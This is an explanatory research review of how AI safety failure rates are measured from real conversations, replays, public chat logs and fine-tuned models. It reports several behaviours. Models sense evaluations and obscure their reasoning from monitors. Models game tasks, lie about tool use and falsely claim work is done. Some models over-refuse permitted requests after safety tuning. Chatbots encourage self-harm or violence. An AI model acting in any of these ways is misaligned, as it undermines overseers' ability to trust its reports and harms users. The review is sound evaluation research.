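Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways to see whether replays made the model suspect a test. The first was the sorting test described earlier, with a separate copy of the model as the detector. For the second, a monitor searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before each reply for statements that its alignment was being tested. For the third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model would be graded or overseen.

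| Source of conversations | Detector labels it an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics contest) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

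Two private OpenAI tests, which the table omits, gave similar results on the first measure. The detector's reasoning suggested it relied on obvious features such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests were mostly from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

These results show that replayed conversations don't look like tests. The detector wasn't used to compare replays with live use, so a model might still be able to tell them apart. There was a slight difference in how often GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test: roughly 54 of 299,000 real conversations and 21 of 300,000 replayed ones, a gap too large to be chance. The difference is reassuring, since the replays seemed to raise less suspicion of a test.

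The first measure is also weak evidence of what GPT-5.2 was thinking when it wrote its replies. A detector that is asked whether something is a test may pick up clues that the model would have ignored while solving a maths problem. On AIME, for example, the detector identified nearly every conversation as a test, but the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test and rarely considered how it would be graded.

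A low rate of suspicion also does not show that a model behaves the same way in replay as in use. Replays of the next model, GPT-5.4, underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, probably for a reason unrelated to suspicion. Measuring the effect of suspicion would require giving a model the same task with and without signs of a test. Williams and colleagues instead had monitors judge from the model's written reasoning how much suspicion of a test had influenced its decisions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average influence was 1.14 in the tests for scheming and less than 0.001 in both real and replayed use. This supports using replays, but only if the model writes down what it is thinking.

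Newer models are more suspicious that they are being tested, even in replays. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, but OpenAI gives less weight to this comparison because several models produced those conversations, and Astra might be equally suspicious in real work. Measuring Astra's rate in its own live use would show whether it is.

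OpenAI also left out the tasks in which either model had expressed awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious misconduct flags than Sol. But a model can be suspicious without writing it down, and this check would miss that. According to the same report, Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, so the check is weaker for Astra than it would have been for an older model.

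Models still identify replayed conversations as tests less often than invented scenarios. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists evaluation awareness as an issue for fixed tests and groups deployment simulation with monitoring of training and real use.

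### Replaying conversations that use tools

Replaying a conversation with a chat model that only writes text takes little more than the earlier messages. Replaying the work of an agent that edits files or calls online services also requires those files and services as they were at the time. By the time of the replay, the files have changed and the services may return different responses. A single coding task can involve hundreds of these edits and calls, and one different action early on can make every later response in the log irrelevant.

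Connecting the new model to live systems would make the test realistic, but it could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. For example, a model that tends to delete data might delete real data during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to write the responses that the tools would have given. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, and they gave the simulator four kinds of help:

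- the original conversation, so that an identical request gets the recorded response, including any temporary error
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool requests and responses
- read-only access to online services

Recording the errors matters because unexpected tool failures often provoke misconduct. A simulation without them would probably make the model look better behaved than it is.

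To test realism, the researchers showed another model, the judge, a real and a simulated version of the same final turn, in random order, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the result doesn't just reflect the weaknesses of a fixed judge, although a stronger one might still notice differences.

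The later results are a little worse. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version fooled it 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The lower rates may reflect a better judge rather than a poorer simulation.

A simulator could also look real on average but produce the wrong failure rates, if it is convincing in ordinary tasks and wrong in the few where the model does something dangerous. The evidence on failure rates is encouraging but limited. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks and found rates of misconduct similar to those in the real data. Simulation is hardest when a new model takes a different route from the old one, because the original conversation then contains little that the simulator can use. A new and surprising kind of misconduct is likely to be one of these cases.

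Few other companies have published anything comparable. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated conversations before launch. Any tool that would change a customer's records returns an invented response in the correct format. The simulation caught failed tool requests and a faulty server setup. Running 100 conversations took less than ten minutes. Most of the engineering work went into keeping the invented responses, login details and simulated customers consistent with the real system. Nubank uses the simulation to screen out bad versions, which is a more modest use than forecasting a failure rate, and still relies on results with real customers to decide what to deploy.

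### How well does WildChat predict ChatGPT's failures?

OpenAI's researchers tested whether the first release of WildChat, from 2023 and 2024, could replace recent private traffic. They drew 100,000 conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared the failure rates with those they had measured in ChatGPT.

There were good reasons to expect this to fail, besides the log's age and its probable lack of sensitive conversations. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, WildChat's creators guess that its users were more technically minded and more "online" than average, but nobody knows who they were. In addition, the WildChat test uses the last message of each conversation, while OpenAI's forecasts draw from all user messages, which gives long conversations more weight.

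Williams and colleagues found that the WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If a failure's real rate is 40 per 100,000, a forecast that is off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 16 or 98, and one that is off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 23 or 70. The WildChat forecasts are clearly worse, but they are still accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000.

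Evaluators often mainly want to know which of two models is safer. Evaluations on WildChat identified the safer model in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too unreliable to decide a close case in a single category. The simulation on private data got the direction right in 20 of 27 comparisons, or 74%, though these covered only disallowed content.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, the companion article by Sheahan and Carroll, adds o3 and GPT-5 to the three models in the paper. Across all failure categories and models, WildChat rates and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Like the paper's correlation of 0.91, this partly reflects stable differences between categories, so a better test is whether WildChat ranks the five models correctly within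 a single category. The average rank correlation within categories was 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. WildChat rates therefore do reflect differences between models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, for example, appeared on WildChat prompts at a rate similar to that in real use, which also suggests that the bad forecast for GPT-5.4 wasn't due to a lack of suitable prompts.

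Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because companies rarely let them see a model's full reasoning. OpenAI's graders need that reasoning to identify fabricated facts, for example. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misconduct rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll report a rise from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and say their figures may differ slightly from those of Williams and colleagues because they analysed more models.

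WildChat's errors were much larger for failures connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six of the eight kinds of misconduct in this agentic group, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold, which would be far higher if six of the eight categories typically had errors that much larger than the rest. The article calls the 37-fold figure a "raw" error, so it may leave out the smoothing that keeps near-zero rates from producing enormous ratios. Sheahan and Carroll's formal scoring rule also showed significantly larger errors for the agentic categories, so WildChat is weaker there, though how much weaker is uncertain.

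The real rates for those six categories came from ChatGPT, where long agentic tasks are much less common than in Codex. Nobody has tested whether a public log can predict how a coding agent behaves.

Even the average of 2.44-fold is probably a best case for outside researchers. OpenAI generated the WildChat replies with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses. Outside researchers usually reach a model through its programming interface, without ChatGPT's instructions, tools or filters. This difference in environment adds a source of error that OpenAI's test largely avoided.

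### Fifteen models from four companies

The advantage of a public log over private data is that anyone can give the same prompts to every company's models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI. GPT-5.4 graded the responses and flagged any it classified as misaligned.

Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated safety audits. Petri instead generates long conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct, such as deception or resistance to human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973. Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri results from a published chart with some unlabeled points, and had to infer those models' names from their release dates.

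This agreement is surprising for a method that uses short, old and mostly harmless conversations. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The first is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations. The second, which they call more cautious, is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults such as made-up facts or poor judgement about when to refuse. If so, both methods measure general quality, and neither ranking is much evidence about rare and serious misconduct.

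The second explanation seems more likely, because a 10,000-prompt sample of ordinary conversations will contain few opportunities for a model to do anything like resist oversight. A simpler possibility is that newer models do better on both tests, so the two rankings agree largely because both follow release dates. Comparing models released at about the same time would show how much agreement remains.

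An OpenAI model judged OpenAI's models, so the ranking may reflect the favouritism discussed in the previous section. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge this risk. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's judges may share a preference. The agreement with Petri is better evidence, because Anthropic has no reason to build a tool that favours OpenAI. But it covers only 11 of the models, and it can't rule out a bias that widens or narrows the gaps between models without changing their order. Repeating the comparison with judges from the other three companies would be cheap and would answer most of the objection.

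Favouritism is less of a concern for the WildChat forecasts of OpenAI's own models, because the same grader scored both the WildChat replies and the real ones.

### Would WildChat work for other companies' models?

Sheahan and Carroll could check WildChat only against ChatGPT. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well because it consists of conversations with older OpenAI models. When a Claude or Gemini model continues one of these conversations, it has to follow replies in the style of another company's model. People may also use Claude and Gemini for different purposes. Williams and colleagues raise this doubt themselves and ask other companies to compare public logs with their own traffic.

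Nobody seems to have independently replicated the validation. Doing so would require real failure rates, which companies seldom release. Outside researchers have used WildChat for related work. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cuts off WildChat conversations and has models continue them, but to test whether models explain their own behaviour correctly. Because many of the prompts are automated, it keeps at most five that begin with the same 100 characters. It also adds examples with tools or system instructions from other public datasets, which make up nearly 9% of the total. Both changes make the test more varied, but the prompts are no longer a random sample of anyone's traffic, so a failure rate measured on them wouldn't predict the rate in live use.

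*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. However, it studies the replies that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 originally gave, and it excludes conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, where most disallowed content would be.

Newer logs would help with age, but each has drawbacks. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the larger WildChat release includes conversations with GPT-4o and o1, but the most recent part of the release is the least natural. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period, apparently from automated use, and based their main analysis only on data from before September 2024. An evaluator who did the same would lose the last 11 months of data. *Worth the Wait?* also uses conversations from March to May 2026 on compar:IA, a public chatbot platform, and the collections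 of shared conversations described in the first section include material from this year. None of these sources comes with evidence that it predicts real failure rates.

OpenAI could supply some of that evidence without publishing private conversations by rerunning its WildChat comparison on the newer logs. It could also let the outside assessors who now work on its premises replay private traffic and apply their own graders. They could then check the published rates directly and would have less need for a public substitute.

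## Does a safety score survive further fine-tuning?

A published safety score describes one version of a model, but people often change a model before they use it. A hospital might fine-tune an open model on medical questions, or a shop might train one to answer in its own style. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face derived from four small ones. Fine-tuning can make a model much less safe even when the training data contains nothing harmful.

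Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat both gave more harmful replies on average after training on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers (recounted in Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). Those models are now obsolete, but researchers have since found the same effect in newer ones.

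### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

A typical fine-tuning set contains many questions with direct answers and no refusals. Training on it makes the model more likely to answer requests directly, including ones it used to refuse.

Further fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but it doesn't seem to erase the model's ability to identify harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a safety-trained model with a copy trained further on 100 harmless examples. The copy still had the internal signal for refusing, but its signal for complying had become stronger. Replacing the copy's final-layer activity with the original's restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. Ten safety examples also brought the copy's rate of unsafe replies back to zero.

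Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account. They divide the effect of a training step into a driving force, which depends on whether the new data looks more like the model's safe replies or its unsafe ones, and a rebound force, which pulls the model away from its current habits. In the simplest version of their theory,

rebound = −a × Σuᵢ² + (1 − a) × Σvᵢ²

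Here a is the probability that the reply will be safe, uᵢ is the probability that the next word is i in a safe reply, and vᵢ is the same for an unsafe reply. A sum of squares is close to 1 if the model nearly always chooses the same word, and close to 0 if its choices vary. Suppose a is 0.9 and Σvᵢ² is 0.1. If almost every refusal starts with the same word, Σuᵢ² might be 0.9, and the rebound is −0.80. If refusals start in many different ways and Σuᵢ² is 0.2, the rebound is only −0.17. So the theory predicts that a model which refuses with one stock phrase will stop refusing sooner. Huang and colleagues' experiments with more and less varied training data agree with this prediction.

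The content of the new data also matters. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the Alpaca and Dolly questions, it ended up much less harmful if it was trained on its own answers instead of those supplied with the datasets. The harm therefore came mostly from learning unfamiliar answers, and less from fine-tuning itself.

### Tests on written harmful instructions

Most studies of this problem test models on harmful instructions that researchers wrote or compiled. Guo and colleagues used one such set, HEx-PHI, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the replies. They fine-tuned two open models on Alpaca, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, which uses less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. The table shows the share of harmful instructions that got an unsafe reply.

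| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The largest increases come from training that also damaged the models in other ways. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training all its weights on 100 examples, so a customer who checked quality would probably reject that version. The LoRA version trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying because it still scored 65.3% on MMLU and would have seemed fine to a customer who didn't test its safety.

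Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two other small open models and tested them on 440 unsafe instructions. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed used in training. With the same data and settings but different seeds, one model complied with between 73% and 82% of the instructions.

Other results are less uniform. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models with LoRA, mostly on tasks such as school mathematics, where they could check that the training had worked. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts, graded mainly by Meta's Llama Guard 3. Safety generally fell early in training and then recovered, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions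 answered the safety prompts with a single letter, and the grader labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so part of an apparent loss of safety can be a loss of coherence.

The purpose of fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict how it affects safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, was safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after training on mathematics or programming, generated written reasoning that justified answering harmful requests, then answered them. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), training four models on ShareGPT conversations to make them warmer raised the success rate of jailbreaks for two of them.

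### Tests on real user prompts

Very few studies have used real user prompts to measure how harmless fine-tuning affects safety. Guo and colleagues did so as a side check. They took a model that had received extra safety training and fine-tuned it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Its score on real user prompts from WildChat fell from 64.2 to 27.0 (higher is safer). Its score on StrongReject, a set of harmful instructions written for testing, also fell sharply, from 90.5 to 47.0. But the WildChat result is weak evidence because, in describing that test, they don't say which model they used, how many prompts there were, or what the score measures.

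More studies have used WildChat to test fine-tuning meant to improve safety. *UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sampled 370 toxic English conversations. GPT-4o rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and the paper counted replies rated 4 or lower as safe, which is a lenient threshold.

Their method copies part of the network in three layers that distinguish well between harmful and harmless requests. It trains the copies on 1,000 harmful requests, then trains a router to send harmful requests to the copies and harmless ones to the original parts. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same safety data, and measured over-refusal with XSTest.

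| Model | Version | Safe on WildChat | Permitted XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 63.2% | 6.4% |
| | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 62.2% | 9.2% |
| | UpSafe°C | 79.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 84.1% | 3.6% |
| | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 91.9% | 20.0% |
| | UpSafe°C | 93.8% | 18.0% |

With UpSafe°C, Llama gave 61 more safe replies out of 370 than the original model, without refusing needlessly more often, and its general ability stayed about the same. Qwen also gave more safe replies, but it made five times as many needless refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama gave four fewer safe replies on WildChat, although its StrongReject score, already 98.7%, rose slightly.

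In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 254 harmful WildChat prompts. They fine-tuned five small reasoning models from DeepSeek on 15,000 examples of refusing after reasoning about the risk. The largest model's refusal rate on the WildChat prompts rose from 49.6% to 67.8%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 63.6% to 88.0%. But the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts also rose, from 8.4% to 88.8%, although Zhang and colleagues call the increase in refusals of safe requests slight. Most of that model's apparent gain in safety could come from refusing more requests of any kind.

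WildChat scores from different studies are not comparable. Sun and colleagues scored the two models in the table above at 63.2% and 84.1%. Guo and colleagues worked with the same two models, but scored the ordinary version of their model at 16.0. Whichever of the two models that was, most of the gap must come from differences in the choice of prompts, the grader and the scoring rule.

### Fine-tuning on data from real users

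User logs can also supply training data. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for jailbreaks and found about 5,700 distinct tactics. Language models then used these tactics to write new prompts. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with replies. The prompts are direct harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble each kind. Only the tactics came from users, although Sun and colleagues describe WildJailbreak as prompts from real conversations.

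The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, with or without 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak.

| Training data | Direct harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| With all four kinds of safety data | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| With harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

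The harmless examples kept the model from learning to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. With them, refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose only from 8.4% to 8.8%. General ability barely suffered. The score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29, while the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

Data from users can also make a model less safe. Chai Research runs a chatbot app in which users can edit the chatbot's replies. The company fine-tuned two versions of one model, one on all the edits and the other only on edits that OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*). A different classifier then scored 10,000 replies from each version. Average safety was 60.0% before the fine-tuning, 70.2% after fine-tuning on the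 filtered edits and 45.7% after fine-tuning on all the edits.

Filtering clearly seems to have helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The classifier scored each version on conversations with its own group of new users, who may have said different things to a chatbot that answered more crudely. The company also had a commercial reason to use the unfiltered edits. Compared with an earlier model, the number of users who came back after 30 days was 27.6% higher with all the edits and 20.6% higher with the filtered ones. Using a filter to block unsafe replies from the version trained on all the edits raised its safety score to 62.2% and its gain in returning users to 34.5%.

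### A fair before-and-after test

The Chai comparison would have been stronger if both versions had answered the same messages. A fair test gives the original and the fine-tuned model identical prompts, with the same system instructions, sampling settings and grader, and compares the two replies to each prompt. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that keeps the benchmarks, graders and settings fixed in this way and reports over-refusal separately.

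Suppose a customer tests both versions on 400 unsafe prompts from a log:

| | Safe after | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe before | 358 | 18 |
| Unsafe before | 6 | 18 |

The unsafe rate rose from 24 in 400 (6%) to 36 in 400 (9%). If the customer had only these totals, the increase of 3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, and chance could explain it. But most prompts got the same verdict both times and say nothing about the change. Only 24 prompts changed, 18 for the worse and 6 for the better. With b prompts that got worse, c that got better and n in total,

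standard error of the change = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

which gives 1.2 points. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time. The same prompts and replies therefore give much clearer evidence when the customer compares them in pairs.

The customer should also run permitted requests through both models. If the fine-tuned model refuses 8 of 200 permitted requests and the original refuses 20, fine-tuning has probably made the model more willing to answer everything. Someone should read the 18 new failures, because whether the change is worthwhile depends on how serious they are.

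Sampling several replies per prompt gives a steadier result than sampling one, as long as the evaluator averages each prompt's replies before comparing the pairs. A customer who wants to know whether a training recipe is safe, not just one model made with it, also has to repeat the training with different seeds.

### What a provider's score tells a customer

A model with a high safety score can score poorly after further fine-tuning, and even fall below a model that started with a lower score. Guo and colleagues gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000, until neither gave any unsafe replies on HEx-PHI. The ordinary model gave unsafe replies to 6.2% of the prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on 100 harmless examples. Afterwards, the first copy gave unsafe replies to 85.7% of the prompts, the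 second to 59.6%, and the ordinary model to 75.4%. Anyone who had chosen the first copy over the ordinary model for its original score would have ended up with the less safe model.

A provider may add safeguards for customers who fine-tune through its service. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, it became less harmful than the original. They suspect that OpenAI applied extra safeguards during training or when the model replied, and they found a mention of a safety evaluation in the training log. They tested only one model this way, in 2025, and outsiders can't see any safeguards OpenAI used. Someone who downloads an open model and trains it has no such protection unless they add it.

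Nearly all of these studies used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the results may differ for the largest current models. A provider's score is still useful for choosing which models to try. After fine-tuning, the customer has to measure safety again, preferably with prompts from the people who will use the product.

### When test prompts leak into training data

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are public, so developers can train on the conversations that evaluators use as tests. A model that has learned good replies to particular prompts will score better on them than on new ones. Suppose 30% of the test prompts were in the training data, and the model replies safely to 99% of those but to only 85% of new prompts. It will then score 0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 85%, or 89.2%. The measured unsafe rate is 10.8%, but the rate on new prompts is 15%.

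Searching the training data for copies of the test prompts catches only the simplest kind of leakage. Training on WildJailbreak exposes a model to tactics from both public logs, even if the training data contains none of the original prompts. The results in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* suggest how much this exposure may help. Training on WildJailbreak cut the success rate of disguised requests made by the same method as the training data from 71.0% to 1.7%. For a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks, the rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%.

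Test prompts that leak into training data can distort a before-and-after comparison in either direction. If the customer's training data includes test prompts with safe replies, fine-tuning will appear to improve safety more than it did. If the provider had already trained on the test prompts, the original score is too high, and some of the later fall may come from the model forgetting those replies. Testing on conversations recorded after both rounds of training avoids this, except where users repeat old jailbreaks that were in the training data. A customer with a working product can test on its own users' conversations, as long as it keeps them out of the next round of fine-tuning.

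## What does a failure rate say about harm to users?

A failure rate measures how often a model's replies are unsafe. Even a perfectly accurate rate doesn't measure how many people received those replies or what they did after the conversation, when harm often happens.

### From an unsafe reply to harm

Whether a model's unsafe replies hurt anyone depends on six things:

1. how often users send messages that could draw out an unsafe reply
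2. how often the model fails on those messages
3. whether another safeguard, such as an output filter, stops the reply before the user sees it
4. how severe the content is
5. whether it adds to what the user could already do
6. whether anyone acts on it

A not-unsafe rate measured on a flagged or hard set covers only the second. A rate from a random sample combines the first two. A rate measured in real conversations after release can also reflect the third, provided the log records what the user saw. A not-unsafe rate never covers the last three.

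Suppose a service handles one billion turns and its model gives an unsafe reply in 10 of every 100,000, or 100,000 in total. If filters stop half of them, 50,000 reach users. If one in ten of those gives help that the user couldn't easily have found elsewhere, 5,000 remain, and if one user in 100 acts on that help, there are 50 harmful acts. All the shares after the failure rate are invented, and the last two are especially hard to estimate. If both were three times as high, there would be 450 harmful acts, and if both were a third as high, about six. Measuring the failure rate more precisely would barely narrow that range.

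The links between a failure and harm also affect each other. Someone who disguises a request to get it past a filter is probably more likely than average to act on the answer, so the replies a filter misses may be more dangerous than the ones it stops. If so, multiplying the average share for each link would understate the harm.

The fifth link is different for a user in distress. A reply that encourages a suicidal person may contain no new information, but it can still leave the person in more danger than a different reply would have. Whether it did can't be determined from a log, which contains only the reply the person got.

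Severity is easier to measure. In the work on finding failures from users' reactions, Sheahan had language models score each failure from 0 to 7. GPT-5 matched human experts' scores more closely than the older models o3 and o1 did. A developer could use such scores to publish separate rates for mild and serious failures.

### Failures per turn and failures per user

The same failure rate per turn can affect very different numbers of users. If the service has 50 million users, the 100,000 unsafe replies in the example could reach 0.2% of them (100,000 people who get one each) or 0.004% (2,000 people who get 50 each). The second case may well be worse, since 50 replies that support a delusion can do more damage than one. Counting affected users would miss this, because it treats a person who got one bad reply the same as a person who got 50.

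Heavy users run a greater risk even if every turn is equally likely to go wrong. With a failure rate of r per turn, the chance that someone gets at least one unsafe reply in m turns is

1 − (1 − r)^m

At 10 failures per 100,000 turns, this is 0.2% for a person with 20 turns and 39% for a person with 5,000.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates by user and by message for three signs of distress or dependence:

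| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The two columns also show some clustering of messages that suggest psychosis or mania. If we assume the average user sends 20 messages a week, about 0.2% of users would send at least one such message if they were spread at random. The estimate is 0.07%, so these users send about three each on average. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the figure for messages includes implicit signs, while the figure for users counts only explicit ones.

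These numbers describe what users wrote, not how often ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies by 65–80%, but without the starting rates nobody can work out how many people still got a bad reply. The company warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and the clinicians who judged the replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

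Failures can be far more concentrated than this. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people whose chatbot use had caused psychological harm, according to them or their families. A language model labelled the 391,562 messages in their logs. Conversations had a median of 14 messages but a mean of 82, so much of the material came from very long ones.

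The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. If chatbots wrote half of all the messages, they made such claims in about 41,500 replies. In a service with one billion turns, these 19 people's conversations alone would add about 4 per 100,000 turns to the rate of such claims. An evaluator who drew 200,000 turns at random would find about eight of these replies, and they would look like unrelated mistakes.

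Grading replies one at a time also doesn't show how a conversation develops. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. The chatbot's expressions of interest may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked for longer.

The logs contain 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The logs also contain 82 messages about violence towards others, and the chatbots encouraged it in 33.3% of these cases. (One passage of the paper gives 17%, but that seems to be the share in which they discouraged it.) Moore and colleagues chose these users because something had gone wrong, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, so the percentages don't apply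 to distressed users in general or to current models.

### What counts as harm in studies of real use

A conversation can harm someone without containing anything a content policy forbids. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leads people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't truly their own, or act against their values.

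A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe, mainly for the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does afterwards. For example, confirming a user's belief in a government plot counts as severe potential to distort beliefs. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

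| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that beliefs were distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions against the user's own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The search for signs of harm also covered conversations with moderate potential, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not give the share of severe cases that led to distorted beliefs. These rates are per conversation, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's rates per reply.

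The researchers consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Grading errors could make the figures too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe would meet that standard, and when rates are below one in 1,000, a few such errors would noticeably inflate them.

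About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If programmers started using Claude more, the overall rate would fall even if nothing improved for people asking about their relationships.

Sheahan started from the user's reaction instead. He used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then to look for something ChatGPT had done to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't report how common either the mood changes or the violations were, so the method helps find failures but gives no rate of harm.

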